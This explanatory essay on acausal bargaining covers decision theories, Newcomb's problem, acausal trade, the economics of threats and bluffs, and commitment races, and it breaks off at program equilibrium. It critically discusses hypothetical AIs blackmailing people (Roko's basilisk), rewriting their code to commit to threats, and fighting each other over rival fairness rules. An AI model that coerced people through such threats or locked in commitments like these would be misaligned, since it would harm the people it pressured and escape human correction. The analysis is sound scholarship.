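# Shared information and trust as conditions for acausal bargaining

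## The basic ideas behind bargaining without contact

Acausal bargaining is a hypothetical kind of deal-making between agents that cannot communicate with or affect each other. Each agent works out how the other would decide and acts accordingly. The bargaining is called "acausal" because neither agent's decision causes the other's. The decisions are still correlated, for instance because both agents reason in similar ways or because one models the other. The subject belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. It grew out of the prisoner's dilemma, an old puzzle about cooperation, and became widely known through a 2010 argument that a future artificial intelligence (AI) might be able to threaten people living today.

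### The prisoner's dilemma, against a stranger and against a copy

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, ran the first experiment with the game in 1950. Two players sit in separate rooms, and each chooses once, without contact, to cooperate or to defect. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use these payoffs:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
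|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | $1,000,000 each | You get $0, the other gets $1,001,000 |
| **You defect** | You get $1,001,000, the other gets $0 | $1,000 each |

You are $1,000 better off defecting whatever the other player does, which game theorists call dominance. But if both players defect, they get $1,000 each, when they could have had a million each by cooperating. The exact sums do not matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines the game by the order of the payoffs alone, from best to worst: defecting alone, mutual cooperation, mutual defection, and cooperating alone. Players who meet repeatedly can reward or punish each other's earlier moves, which may be enough to keep both cooperating. They cannot do this in a one-shot game because there is no later round.

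Now suppose the other player is an exact psychological copy of you, and both of you know it. The main decision theories differ on what you should do in this case.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best. A player who follows CDT assigns some probability *q* to the copy cooperating and holds *q* fixed when comparing acts, since nothing done in one room affects the other. The expected payoff is *q* × $1,000,000 from cooperating and *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 from defecting, so the player defects whatever the value of *q*. The copy reasons the same way, and each receives $1,000.

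Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about the world. An EDT player treats their own choice as evidence of what their copy chose. Learning that you cooperated tells you that your copy did too, which is worth $1,000,000, while learning that you defected is worth only $1,000. So the EDT player cooperates. Critics reply that this confuses signs with causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes cooperation with a copy as "auspicious but not efficacious".

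Logical decision theories, which include timeless, updateless and functional decision theory, also favour cooperation, but for a different reason. An agent that follows one chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anything runs or models that procedure. The player asks what its reasoning should conclude, recognises that the copy will reach the same conclusion, and chooses to cooperate, which pays a million.

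### Newcomb's problem and how strong a link must be

The disagreement persists even when the resemblance is weaker than that of an exact copy, as a second puzzle shows. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already predicted your choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone.

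CDT agents take both boxes, since the contents are settled and the extra thousand is free. EDT agents take one, provided the predictor is good enough. Let *p* be the chance, as the agent sees it, that the prediction is right whichever choice the agent makes. Then:

- taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000;
- taking both is worth (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

The first sum is larger when 2*p* exceeds 1.001, or *p* exceeds 0.5005. An EDT agent therefore gives up the $1,000 even when the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss. At 99% accuracy, the two sums are $990,000 and $11,000.

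The philosopher David Lewis showed in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that, in general, EDT favours leaving the thousand when the predictor's estimated reliability, averaged over the two possible choices, exceeds (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. The threshold is low here because the prize is a thousand times the sacrifice. If the two sums were nearly equal, the predictor would have to be nearly perfect. How much one agent must know about another therefore depends on what is at stake.

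Lewis's larger claim was that the two puzzles are "one and the same problem". In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can take a thousand dollars or leave it, and each receives a million only if the other leaves the thousand. In Newcomb's problem, the million depends on a prediction of the player's choice. Lewis pointed out that a good way to predict someone's choice is to build a replica of them, put it in the same predicament and see what it does. The other prisoner is already such a replica, though usually a poor one. The prediction can come before, during or after the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. This matters later in the report because it allows one of the two parties to live in the other's future. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists arguments by Hurley and by Bermúdez that the puzzles differ significantly.

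Lewis himself favored defecting and two-boxing, however alike the players and however reliable the prediction. Two-boxers accept that one-boxers end up richer, but answer that the problem rewards irrationality. Some add, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box in advance, even though the act itself is a mistake. The dispute is still open. For bargaining without contact, though, the correct theory may matter less than the theory the other party follows, since that determines how the other party will behave.

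### Where EDT and the logical theories come apart

EDT and the logical theories agree on the cases so far, but they disagree on two further cases. Both are relevant to what sort of link can make a bargain possible.

In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, nearly always, a fatal cancer. The standard formulation of EDT recommends against smoking because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as an error. A predictor's guess depends on how the agent decides because the predictor has a model of the agent, in effect a "twin" inside its mind, whereas the lesion contains no such model. They compare the predictor and the agent to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048, although neither has influenced the other. If both calculators happen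 to be pink, their colours have no such connection. A functional decision theorist counts only the connection between the sums, and so takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the lesion problem.

The second case makes both of Newcomb's boxes transparent. The predictor puts in the million only if she expects the agent to leave the thousand on seeing two full boxes. An agent who sees two full boxes already knows what they contain, so CDT and EDT agents now both take everything. A functional decision theorist still leaves the thousand, reasoning that a predictor who expected anything else would have left out the million. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of this view, grants that nearly everyone who leaves the thousand ends up with a million but maintains that taking both boxes is the rational choice.

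The functional theorist is distinguished by a willingness to stick to a policy, a complete plan of what to do on each possible observation, after the observation has come in. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, from 2009, is the best-known statement of that idea. A draft of *Cheating Death in Damascus* presents functional decision theory as a generalisation of Dai's theory and a successor to the timeless decision theory that Yudkowsky published in 2010. The final version (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy*.

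Yudkowsky and Soares admit that functional decision theory lacks a satisfactory general account of how to reason about what would happen if an agent's decision procedure gave a different output. The output is determined by logic, so the question is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 had a different sum. They think the difficulty is technical, and point out that people do a rough version of this reasoning whenever they notice that someone is predicting them.

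### Superrationality

An earlier attempt to justify cooperation relied on similarity alone. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, published it in *Scientific American* in June 1983 and reprinted it in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). He argued that if reasoning alone settles what to do in a symmetrical game, every good reasoner will reach the same answer, just as two schoolchildren in different states who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. So either everyone cooperates or everyone defects, and the first is better. Hofstadter called players who reason this way superrational. The definition is recursive, because superrational players take into account that they are in a group of superrational players. Each must rely on the others to be rational, on the others to rely on everyone being rational, and so on. This requires what game theorists call common knowledge, where everyone knows a fact,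 knows that the others know it, and so on without end.

Hofstadter also tested the argument by writing to twenty friends, asking each to choose once whether to cooperate or defect against all nineteen others. In each pairing, mutual cooperation paid each player $3 and mutual defection $1, while a lone defector got $5 and the cooperator nothing. If all had cooperated, each would have received $57. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Judging by their stated reasons, even most of the cooperators did not follow the argument. One flipped a coin, and another did not want to be recorded as a defector in an international journal.

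This informal exercise among friends does not refute the theory, because Hofstadter called the players very bright in his letter but did not establish that they would all reason as he did. He later wished he had included a paragraph stressing their rationality. The result suggests that intelligence and a symmetrical situation are poor substitutes for common knowledge. The stakes were also less favourable than in the million-dollar version. With payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0, the calculation used for Newcomb's problem implies that, to cooperate, an EDT player would need to think any given opponent about 71% likely (five-sevenths) to make the matching choice.

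Hofstadter described how little doubt it takes to upset such an arrangement. In a game he credited to the mathematician Bob Wolf, twenty people each sit before a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Refraining looks like the obvious choice until a player wonders whether one of the others might waver, realises that all the others must be wondering the same thing, and pushes. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt". The game can collapse purely because the players are unsure of one another, even if nobody wants to exploit anybody.

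### Acausal trade, promises and threats

Contributors to LessWrong, a community blog where much of this theory took shape, define acausal trade as an arrangement in which each of two agents predicts what the other wants and provides it, so that both gain. Unlike superrational players, the agents need not be alike or want the same kind of thing. They may be unable to communicate or affect each other, and neither needs direct evidence that the other exists.

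In their toy example, one agent values time and another values space. Each might find itself in a universe rich in the resource it has little use for. The time-lover could run the space-lover's program in a space-rich universe, giving up little that it values, and the space-lover could do the same for the time-lover in a time-rich one. If each adopts this policy because it predicts that the other's policy is conditional on its own, both do better than if they pursued only their own goals.

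Agents bargaining without contact can't rely on reputation, retaliation or courts, so their deal depends entirely on prediction. The usual answer to the worry that either side could cheat at the last moment is that a good enough predictor would have foreseen the cheating and withheld its own half of the deal. This answer fails if the predictor isn't accurate enough. The same contributors add that each agent must think it sufficiently likely that a suitable partner exists, and that the weaker party must have enough to offer to make the deal worthwhile for the stronger one.

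The two kinds of policy that matter most for what follows are promises and threats. A promise is a policy of benefiting the other party if it complies, and a threat is a policy of harming it if it does not, where carrying out either policy leaves the agent worse off. Both raise the problem of follow-through, because the agent must carry out the policy after the other party's choice is fixed, when doing so can no longer change that choice. An agent that can bind itself to such a promise can use the same means to bind itself to such a threat.

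### Alice, Bob and Roko's argument

The standard illustration comes from the account of the 2010 argument on LessWrong. Alice lives now, and Bob is a program that will exist only after her time. Alice knows Bob's source code exactly and is certain that he will someday run. The code makes Bob do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. She works out from the code what Bob would do in each case, so she seems to have a reason to leave him the money, although he has never communicated with her.

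Whether the threat has any force depends on how Bob decides. If he follows CDT, he will treat Alice's choice as already made and spend nothing on rewarding or punishing it. Alice can see this in his code, so she ignores him. An EDT Bob who already knows what she did would seem to act the same way, for the same reason that an EDT agent takes both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem. A Bob who follows a logical decision theory can reason that, insofar as Alice models him accurately, her model is a copy of his code, so whatever he does is also what the copy does while she is deciding. His policy can then be linked to whether she pays, just as the choices of two copies are linked in the prisoner's dilemma.

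In July 2010, a LessWrong user named Roko put a future AI in Bob's place and living people in Alice's. The AI would be a benevolent superintelligence built to carry out what Yudkowsky had called humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if their values had room to mature. Such an AI would aim to exist as early as possible, because people it could have saved would die during any delay. Roko suggested that it "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors" who knew about existential risks and gave less than their entire disposable income to reducing them. People who had thought about the argument would be the most likely targets, because they had the best chance of simulating the AI's code in their heads. Roko meant this as a reason never to build such an AI. The argument became known as "Roko's basilisk", after the legendary reptile that kills with a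 glance, because just hearing it was supposed to put people in danger.

Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, deleted the post and banned the topic for several years as a precaution against ideas that might harm people who read them. Outsiders took the ban to mean that the site's users believed the argument, and the argument became famous.

Most commenters there rejected it. They first objected, on the basis of causal decision theory, that an AI that already exists gains nothing by punishing people for the past. This objection is incomplete because a logical decision theorist might follow through anyway. The LessWrong account therefore adds that a threat against such an agent requires "a large amount of shared information and trust between the agents", which people and a future AI do not appear to have. Yudkowsky argued along these lines in 2014. He wrote that even two parties who both want to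 cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma must first know certain things about each other, and that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set himself up as a blackmail victim on purpose. He also argued that an AI would prefer to have people believe in the threat without spending resources to carry it out.

The objection is plausible, but "a large amount" is imprecise, and information and trust are separate requirements. Alice's perfect knowledge of Bob's code is an assumption, and it is far from clear how much of that knowledge she could lose before his threat stopped mattering to her. The 50.05% figure does not establish that she could lose nearly all of it, because it assumes a predictor who fills the box according to the prediction. Alice can infer much less from a rough guess about Bob's character about whether he would punish her when doing so also harms him. Bob needs information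 too. If he cannot tell whether Alice ever modelled him, or whether her choice depended on what she found, he has little reason to think his policy made any difference.

Trust here means justified confidence that the other party is what it appears to be and will follow through even when it gains nothing further by doing so. Alice could study Bob's code for years and still lack that confidence if the program that runs might not be the one she read. She needs at least as much trust to rely on a promise, since she has to do her part first and hope that Bob keeps his word.

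Whether a future AI and people alive today could meet these conditions is a separate question, which depends on what people can learn about an AI that hasn't been built yet and what that AI could later reconstruct about them. The answer may also differ between threats and deals, because the target of a threat has good reason to avoid making it credible, while both sides of a deal want it to succeed.

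## When it pays to carry out a threat, and when it pays to refuse one

Roko's argument works only if the AI would punish people who refused to help it. A logical decision theory might give it a reason to punish them after the fact, but Yudkowsky's stronger objection in 2014 was that the AI would do better to bluff. He compared bluffing to defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, in a reply that LessWrong reproduces.

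A player who hopes to cooperate can rule out being cheated only with very strong knowledge of how the other player decides. A threatener cheats by letting people believe in the punishment but never carrying it out. Yudkowsky allowed that two AIs with enough knowledge of each other and a strong wish to cooperate might be able to rule out this kind of cheating. The target of a threat has no such wish, and making sure the threat is real only gives the threatener a reason to carry it out.

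Cold War strategists faced an ordinary version of the same problem. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, observed that threats are inherently somewhat implausible because carrying one out also hurts the threatener. He suggested that a threatener could bind itself irrevocably, put up something it will forfeit if it backs down, leave the victim unsure what the rational course would be, or appear irrational. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, discusses automatic retaliation, handing the decision to someone less tempted to back down, and cutting off one's own retreat.

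These devices work only if the opponent knows about them. Slantchev mentions the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which will contaminate the whole atmosphere if an atomic bomb explodes on Soviet soil. The Soviets have not told the Americans about it, so their commitment deters nobody, even though it is as firm as a commitment can be. Agents without contact have the same problem because they cannot announce what they have bound themselves to do, and the target has to work it out unaided.

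### What a bluff is worth

A small calculation shows how much depends on whether the target gets this right. The numbers are invented and serve only as an illustration. Suppose that compliance is worth *b* to the threatener and that punishing a refusal costs it *c*. Let *p*₁ be the chance that the target complies if the threatener really would punish, and *p*₀ the chance that it complies if the threatener would not. Then:

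- a real threat is worth *p*₁*b* − (1 − *p*₁)*c*;
- a bluff is worth *p*₀*b*.

Punishing is the better policy only if (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*b* exceeds (1 − *p*₁)*c*. With a promise, the party that keeps it loses *d* when the target complies. Keeping the promise is therefore worth *p*₁*b* − *p*₁*d* and breaking it is worth *p*₀*b*, so keeping it is the better policy only if (*p*₁ − *p*₀)*b* exceeds *p*₁*d*.

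With *b* = 100 and *c* = *d* = 10, the four policies compare as follows:

| | Real threat | Bluff | Promise kept | Promise broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ***p*₁ = 0.9, *p*₀ = 0.1** | 89 | 10 | 81 | 10 |
| ***p*₁ = *p*₀ = 0.3** | 23 | 30 | 27 | 30 |

In the top row, the target can usually tell an honest threatener or promiser from a dishonest one, so honesty is much more profitable. In the bottom row, the target complies 30% of the time whether or not the other party is honest. The threatener collects 30 even if it never carries out the threat, so it wastes 7 by punishing refusals. A promiser wastes 3 by keeping its promise.

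The difference *p*₁ − *p*₀ measures the target's responsiveness, which is how much its chance of complying depends on what the other party would really do rather than on what the target imagines. Even a small difference can be enough to make a threat worth carrying out. If *p*₁ is 0.9, a threat is worth carrying out as long as *p*₀ is below 0.89, because the threatener rarely has to punish. At the same rate of compliance, a promise is worth keeping only if *p*₀ is below 0.81.

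When compliance is rare, the comparison reverses. Suppose that one target in a hundred complies with an honest party and none with a dishonest one. Following through then brings in an average of 1 per target. The threatener has to punish the other ninety-nine, at an average cost of 9.9, for a net loss of 8.9. The promiser has to reward only the one who complied, at an average cost of 0.1, for a net gain of 0.9. The difference arises because, as Schelling (1980) pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict*, promises are costly when they succeed and threats are costly when they fail. Carrying out threats against a large population that mostly ignores them therefore costs much more than keeping promises to the same population.

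The probabilities in the formula depend on the threatener's decision theory. For a CDT agent, *p*₁ and *p*₀ are equal, since the target has already chosen. An agent that follows a logical decision theory can treat them as different, but only to the extent that the target's choice depended on an accurate model of the agent. If the agent could skip the punishment without changing anything the target can observe, skipping it is the better policy. A theorem on undetectable deviations, discussed below, makes this precise. Adopting a logical decision theory therefore removes the causal objection to Roko's argument but not the bluffing objection.

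### Small threats and enormous ones

Schelling asked whether a threatener whose commitment is plain to see should make the threat at all. In his model, the threatener gains 1 if the threat succeeds and loses *Y* if he carries it out. The target gains 1 if he defies the threat and goes unpunished, and loses *X* if he is punished. The threatener may commit to punishing defiance with a probability below 1, and a rational target gives in once that probability exceeds 1/(1 + *X*).

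Some threats fail anyway. The threatener may have misread what the target wants, or the message may never have arrived. Suppose *X* and *Y* are both 4 and threats fail in this way 30% of the time. A threat of certain punishment is then worth 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so the threatener would do better to make no threat. A threat to punish with a probability just above one in five still frightens every target who can be frightened, and it is worth about 0.46. Schelling concluded that the best threat in this model is the smallest one that works.

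He also explained why people so often make threats that are far too large. Someone who promises more than necessary must give up the excess to keep the promise. Someone who threatens to blow up both parties, when a threat of mild discomfort would have worked, loses nothing extra if the other party complies. The excess harms the threatener only if the threat might fail and they really would carry it out, so a bluffer can make the threat as extreme as they like.

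A target that maximises expected value complies with a threat if the added chance of punishment, multiplied by the harm, exceeds the loss from complying. The added chance is the probability of punishment after a refusal minus the probability of punishment after compliance. In Schelling's example, a watchdog that sometimes bites people who aren't trespassing therefore gives people less reason to stay off the grass than one that bites only trespassers. If the loss from complying is 10 and the harm is 1,000, an added chance of just over 1% is enough to make the target comply. If the harm is ten million, just over one in a million is enough.

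A terrible enough threat can work without giving the threatener a reason to follow through. A target who imagines a vast harm may comply on a very slight suspicion, but because the fear comes from what the target imagines, it raises *p*₀ along with *p*₁. Suppose that a more frightening story raises both from 0.3 to 0.95. A real threat is now worth 94.5 and a bluff is worth 95, so the threatener gains a great deal from the target's fear but would still lose half a point on average by punishing refusals.

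A target that thinks this through has reason to lower its estimate of the danger, but not to zero, because the threatener might be mistaken about its own interests or might value cruelty for its own sake. If the imagined harm can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny probability of it can dominate an expected-value calculation. Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging". It arises equally when a stranger in the street claims to have magical powers, so it is not specific to acausal reasoning.

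### Refusing as a policy

The target can also change the threatener's incentives by refusing. If the target never yields to anyone, *p*₁ and *p*₀ are both zero. In the running example, a real threat is then worth −10 to the threatener and a bluff is worth 0. A threatener that knows this has no reason to follow through on a threat, and no reason to make one if doing so has any downside.

In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed how threats would work among people who cannot deceive one another. It would pay to become a "threat-fulfiller", someone who always carries out their threats, because everyone else would know it and give way. Others could protect themselves by becoming "threat-ignorers", since a threat-fulfiller who could see this would not threaten them. Parfit thought the best disposition would probably be that of a *trustworthy* threat-ignorer, who keeps promises even at a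 loss and ignores threats. In a 2010 comment on Roko's post, Yudkowsky proposed much the same policy for agents who have no contact with each other. They should engage in every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignore every attempt at acausal blackmail.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, give an example in which an AI clearly does better by refusing a threat. A researcher has the source code of an AI that trades on the stock market, and so can predict its actions perfectly. The researcher has also written a computer virus that would crash the market, costing each of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, during which the AI can stop it by wiring the researcher $100 million. The researcher is very risk-averse and will release the virus only if quite sure that the AI will pay.

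Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays the $100 million demanded because refusing would lose it $150 million. The researcher can foresee this, and so releases the virus. An agent that would refuse never faces the demand. Soares and Fallenstein call the case Counterfactual Blackmail because what protects this agent is how it would act in a situation that never arises.

Refusing can be the cheaper policy even if the researcher often makes mistakes. Suppose the researcher always releases the virus against an agent that would pay, and sometimes releases it by mistake against one that would not. Paying costs $100 million every time. Refusing costs $150 million, but only when the researcher makes the mistake, so it is cheaper on average unless mistakes happen more than two-thirds of the time. That threshold falls as the punishment grows relative to the demand. If the loss were $10 billion, paying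 would be cheaper once mistakes happened more than 1% of the time.

Parfit illustrated the same weakness with a story about two people on a desert island, one of whom has enslaved the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb that would kill them both. The slave becomes a transparent threat-ignorer, and the slavery ends. Then the former master, forgetting this for a moment, demands a coconut and threatens to set off the bomb. The threat-ignorer refuses, and the bomb goes off. Parfit thought it was rational to acquire this disposition but irrational to refuse the coconut, which resembles what some two-boxers think about Newcomb's problem. A functional decision theorist would judge the policy as a whole and regret only the bad luck. On either view, refusing threats protects only against threateners who notice the refusal and adjust to it, not against those who punish regardless, through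 a blunder or out of stubbornness.

A target too afraid to refuse outright can also reduce its responsiveness to zero by not modeling the threatener. In 2010 Yudkowsky told readers not to think about distant blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive to follow through. An agent that never models the threatener cannot tell a real threat from a bluff, so its choice gives the threatener no reason to punish it. This protects the target only from punishment. If it stays frightened and pays 30% of the time, it still loses the money, as the bottom row of the table shows. Refusing also saves the money but requires a firmer commitment, and whether living people can make one is a separate question.

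### A blackmailer that never has to punish anyone

EDT agents have a further weakness, because someone can extract money from them without threatening to do anything. In a second case from Soares and Fallenstein, which they call Evidential Blackmail, the stock-trading AI has heard rumours about the head of a company it has invested in. It puts the chance of a scandal at 0.4% and expects to lose $150 million if there is one. A researcher who is known for honesty, and who can again predict the AI perfectly, finds out whether the scandal is real. The researcher then sends the AI a message asking for $100 million, but only if exactly one of these statements is true:

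- there is no scandal, and the AI will pay on receiving the message;
- there is a scandal, and the AI will not pay on receiving it.

The message describes the whole procedure but doesn't reveal which statement is true. Decision theorists also call the case XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which requires exactly one of two statements to be true.

An EDT agent that gets the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses only $100 million, while if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. Paying would be better news, so it pays. But paying can't change whether the scandal has happened. An agent that pays loses $100.2 million on average, because it hands over $100 million in the 99.6% of cases without a scandal and loses $150 million in the rest. An agent that refuses loses $0.6 million on average, all of it from real scandals. It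 learns bad news from the researcher's message, but it would have borne that loss anyway.

CDT agents refuse, because paying cannot prevent the scandal. Logical decision theorists also refuse, because their policy determines when the message arrives, not whether there is a scandal. Even an EDT agent would refuse if it could fix its policy before any message came. Some defenders of EDT, notably the philosopher Ellery Eells, have argued that an agent with enough self-knowledge would usually avoid this type of mistake. Soares and Fallenstein offer the case as one where that defence fails.

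The researcher loses nothing by following through, so the inequality for threats does not apply. But the scheme works only if the AI knows the procedure and trusts the researcher to have followed it, and if the researcher predicts the AI extremely well. Suppose the predictions were right 99% of the time, whether or not the AI would pay and whether or not there was a scandal. An AI that received the message and considered refusing would put the chance of a scandal at about 28%, for an expected loss of about $43 million. That is less than the $100 million demand, so even an EDT agent would refuse to pay. With these stakes, the researcher's accuracy has to exceed about 99.8%, compared with only 50.05% for Newcomb's predictor. The requirement is so much stricter because a scandal is unlikely to begin with. If a moderately reliable researcher sends the message to an AI that would refuse, the researcher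 is more likely to have mispredicted the AI than to have found a scandal.

### Yielding just rarely enough

Flat refusal is a poor response when the other side is merely driving a hard bargain. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes a split of $10 and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Suppose the proposer demands $6, and the second player thinks $5 each would be fair. Always accepting would encourage everyone to demand $6 or more, but always rejecting would cost the second player $4 whenever the two differ slightly about what is fair.

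Yudkowsky's answer is for the second player to accept the $6 demand with slightly less than 5/6 probability. The proposer then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so they would have done better to ask for the fair amount. The second player still gets about $3.33 on average, compared with nothing from a flat refusal. If the proposer demands $9, the second player accepts with slightly less than 5/9 probability and gets only about 56 cents on average, but the proposer again averages slightly less than $5. The second player's response does not depend on who committed first, so a proposer who announces in advance that the $6 demand is final gets the same treatment.

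The same rule works for a threat, provided the target knows what the threatener stands to gain and lose. In the running example, the threatener gains 100 if the target complies, loses 10 if it carries out the punishment, and gets nothing if it makes no threat. If the target yields with a probability just below 1 in 11, a threatener who always follows through ends up slightly worse off on average than if it had made no threat. The target can therefore give in about 9% of the time, and avoid the punishment on those occasions, without making the threat profitable.

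Bluffing upsets this arrangement because a bluffer loses nothing when the target refuses, so it gains from any chance that the target will yield. The target can safely yield occasionally only if it can tell that the threat is real. Otherwise, the safe policy is never to yield. A target that doesn't know the threatener's payoffs has a similar problem, because it can't work out how low its probability of yielding must be to deter the threat.

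An earlier version of the idea did not use random choices. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, considered a four-round prisoner's dilemma between agents that can read each other's code. Over the four rounds, mutual cooperation is worth 12 to each player and mutual defection is worth 8. One player insists on defecting in one round while the other cooperates in all four, which would give the defector 14 and the other player 9. Yudkowsky would refuse 9, since agents that could read his code would otherwise offer him nothing better. But he would accept a bargain that gave him 10 and the other player 11. Both would get less than the fair outcome of 12 each, so the other player would gain nothing by holding a self-serving view of fairness, but both would still do better than under mutual defection.

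The proposal does not explain where the fair point comes from. Yudkowsky said he was assuming a "magical" solution to that problem and asking what to do once one had it. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalized the idea by giving each player its own "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited, but someone must still specify which outcomes belong in the set. One commenter on the 2013 proposal said that cutting the other side's payoff to punish unfairness looked like "pure blackmail", though perhaps a useful kind while agents have little reason to trust one another.

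### Where a trade ends and a threat begins

Every policy of accepting trades and ignoring threats faces a problem, because someone has to choose the baseline that distinguishes them. A threat leaves the target worse off than the baseline if it refuses, and an offer leaves it better off if it accepts. Suppose a government has been sending aid to a neighbour and says it will stop unless the neighbour dismantles its weapons programme. This is a threat if the baseline is last year, when the neighbour was receiving aid, but an offer of aid if the baseline is a world in which the two countries had never dealt with each other.

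Parfit called a statement of this kind a threat if carrying it out would be worse for both parties, and a warning if it would be worse only for the other party. The government would save money by stopping the aid, so it is giving a warning. This test identifies the cases where it is puzzling that anyone would follow through, because nobody needs a special reason to do what already suits them. It doesn't establish what the neighbour is entitled to expect, or whether the neighbour should refuse.

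A party can also manipulate the baseline. Slantchev advises a state that wants to change another's behaviour to make the status quo unpleasant first and then promise to improve it, so that compliance earns what looks like a reward. An agent that accepted every offer, ignored every threat, and took the present situation as its baseline would be easy to exploit this way. The natural fix is to use as the baseline what each party would have done if it had no hope of influencing the other. But agents that have never met would each have to estimate this baseline, and their estimates could differ.

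There is also no theorem that ideal agents are immune to blackmail. In 2010, Yudkowsky called his policy of trading but ignoring blackmail an "obvious equilibrium", while admitting that timeless decision theory was not yet developed enough to prove this formally. An equilibrium is a set of policies in which no party gains by changing its own policy alone, and blackmail can be one too. If the target is certain to refuse, the threatener does best not to threaten. But if the threatener is certain to punish refusal, and the punishment is worse than the demand, the target does best to yield. Each side therefore wants the other to have to take its policy as given.

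### The race to commit first

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued that this could push agents into committing themselves much too early. He was concerned with what he called consequentialists, agents that choose purely by the expected consequences of their actions, regardless of how their options arose. He described them as bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and as cowards, because they give in to credible threats themselves unless their reputation is at stake. In a game of Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses, the driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel first wins, but if both do so at the same moment, they crash.

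Committing "first" here means committing before learning about the other agents' commitments, regardless of when each agent acts. Each agent learns about the others as it thinks, and it is vulnerable to any commitment it learns about before making its own. Agents on opposite sides of the universe, or in different centuries, could therefore be in a race to commit. Each has a motive to commit before it understands very much, since what it learns about the other side might give it a reason to back down.

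Kokotajlo's main example shows that good intentions don't prevent conflict. Two AIs think about game theory for a while, and each then rewrites itself to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One AI counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its limit. Both are standard definitions of a fair division. The Nash solution maximises the product of the parties' gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. When the AIs meet many years later, they go to war because each sees the other's demand as bullying.

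The two definitions can differ widely. Suppose two parties have $10 to share and one has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution gives each of them $5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives $6.67 to the party that could have used all $10, and $3.33 to the other. If each party uses the definition that favours it, their demands are both reasonable but total $11.67. As in the baseline problem, each sees the other as the aggressor, and here both can do serious harm.

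Kokotajlo considered the objection that threats and ruinous fights are fairly rare among people. He replied that an AI might be able to bind itself permanently just by altering its code, which people can't do, and that an AI that did not expect to live among equals would have less reason to care about its reputation. He was not certain that this was a big problem.

Yudkowsky thinks such races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an apparent commitment. His reply in the ultimatum game was meant to show this: if a responder accepts $4 with the same probability no matter who moved first, nobody gains by moving first. Kokotajlo largely agrees about truly rational agents, but he is not confident that the AIs people build will be rational in this sense. Wei Dai is less sure that a good solution exists even in theory, because he does not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one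 game into a general decision theory.

The responder's policy works because proposers adapt to it. Critics argue that a proposer could adopt a policy one level up, punishing responders according to how far their idea of fairness differs from its own, and wait for them to adapt. Only a prior view about what is fair seems to make one of these policies legitimate and the other an act of aggression. This seems to be the strongest argument against treating immunity to blackmail as a settled feature of rational agents. It shows that the outcome may depend on what each side believed about the other when it committed to its policy, but not that blackmail usually succeeds.

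Commitment races and bluffing require opposite assumptions about what agents can see. Kokotajlo supposed that, in acausal bargaining, many others are observing an agent's thoughts, so it cannot bluff. If the others can't see its thoughts, it can bluff, but it gains nothing by committing early because nobody will notice. An agent might also try to leave the race by refusing to look at its opponent, like a driver in Chicken who puts on a blindfold so that he won't be swayed if the other driver throws away the steering wheel. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) relied on a version of this, in which a superintelligent AI would not simulate the other party until it had made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and then claimed only that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between two commitments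 from escalating into a disaster.

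## Agents that can read each other's code

Bluffing is impossible if each side can read exactly how the other will act. Game theorists study this situation using a program game, in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program takes the other's source code as input and outputs a move, and the two moves determine each player's payoff.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs, one for each player, such that no player could do better by submitting a different program while the others' stayed the same. The idea rests on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

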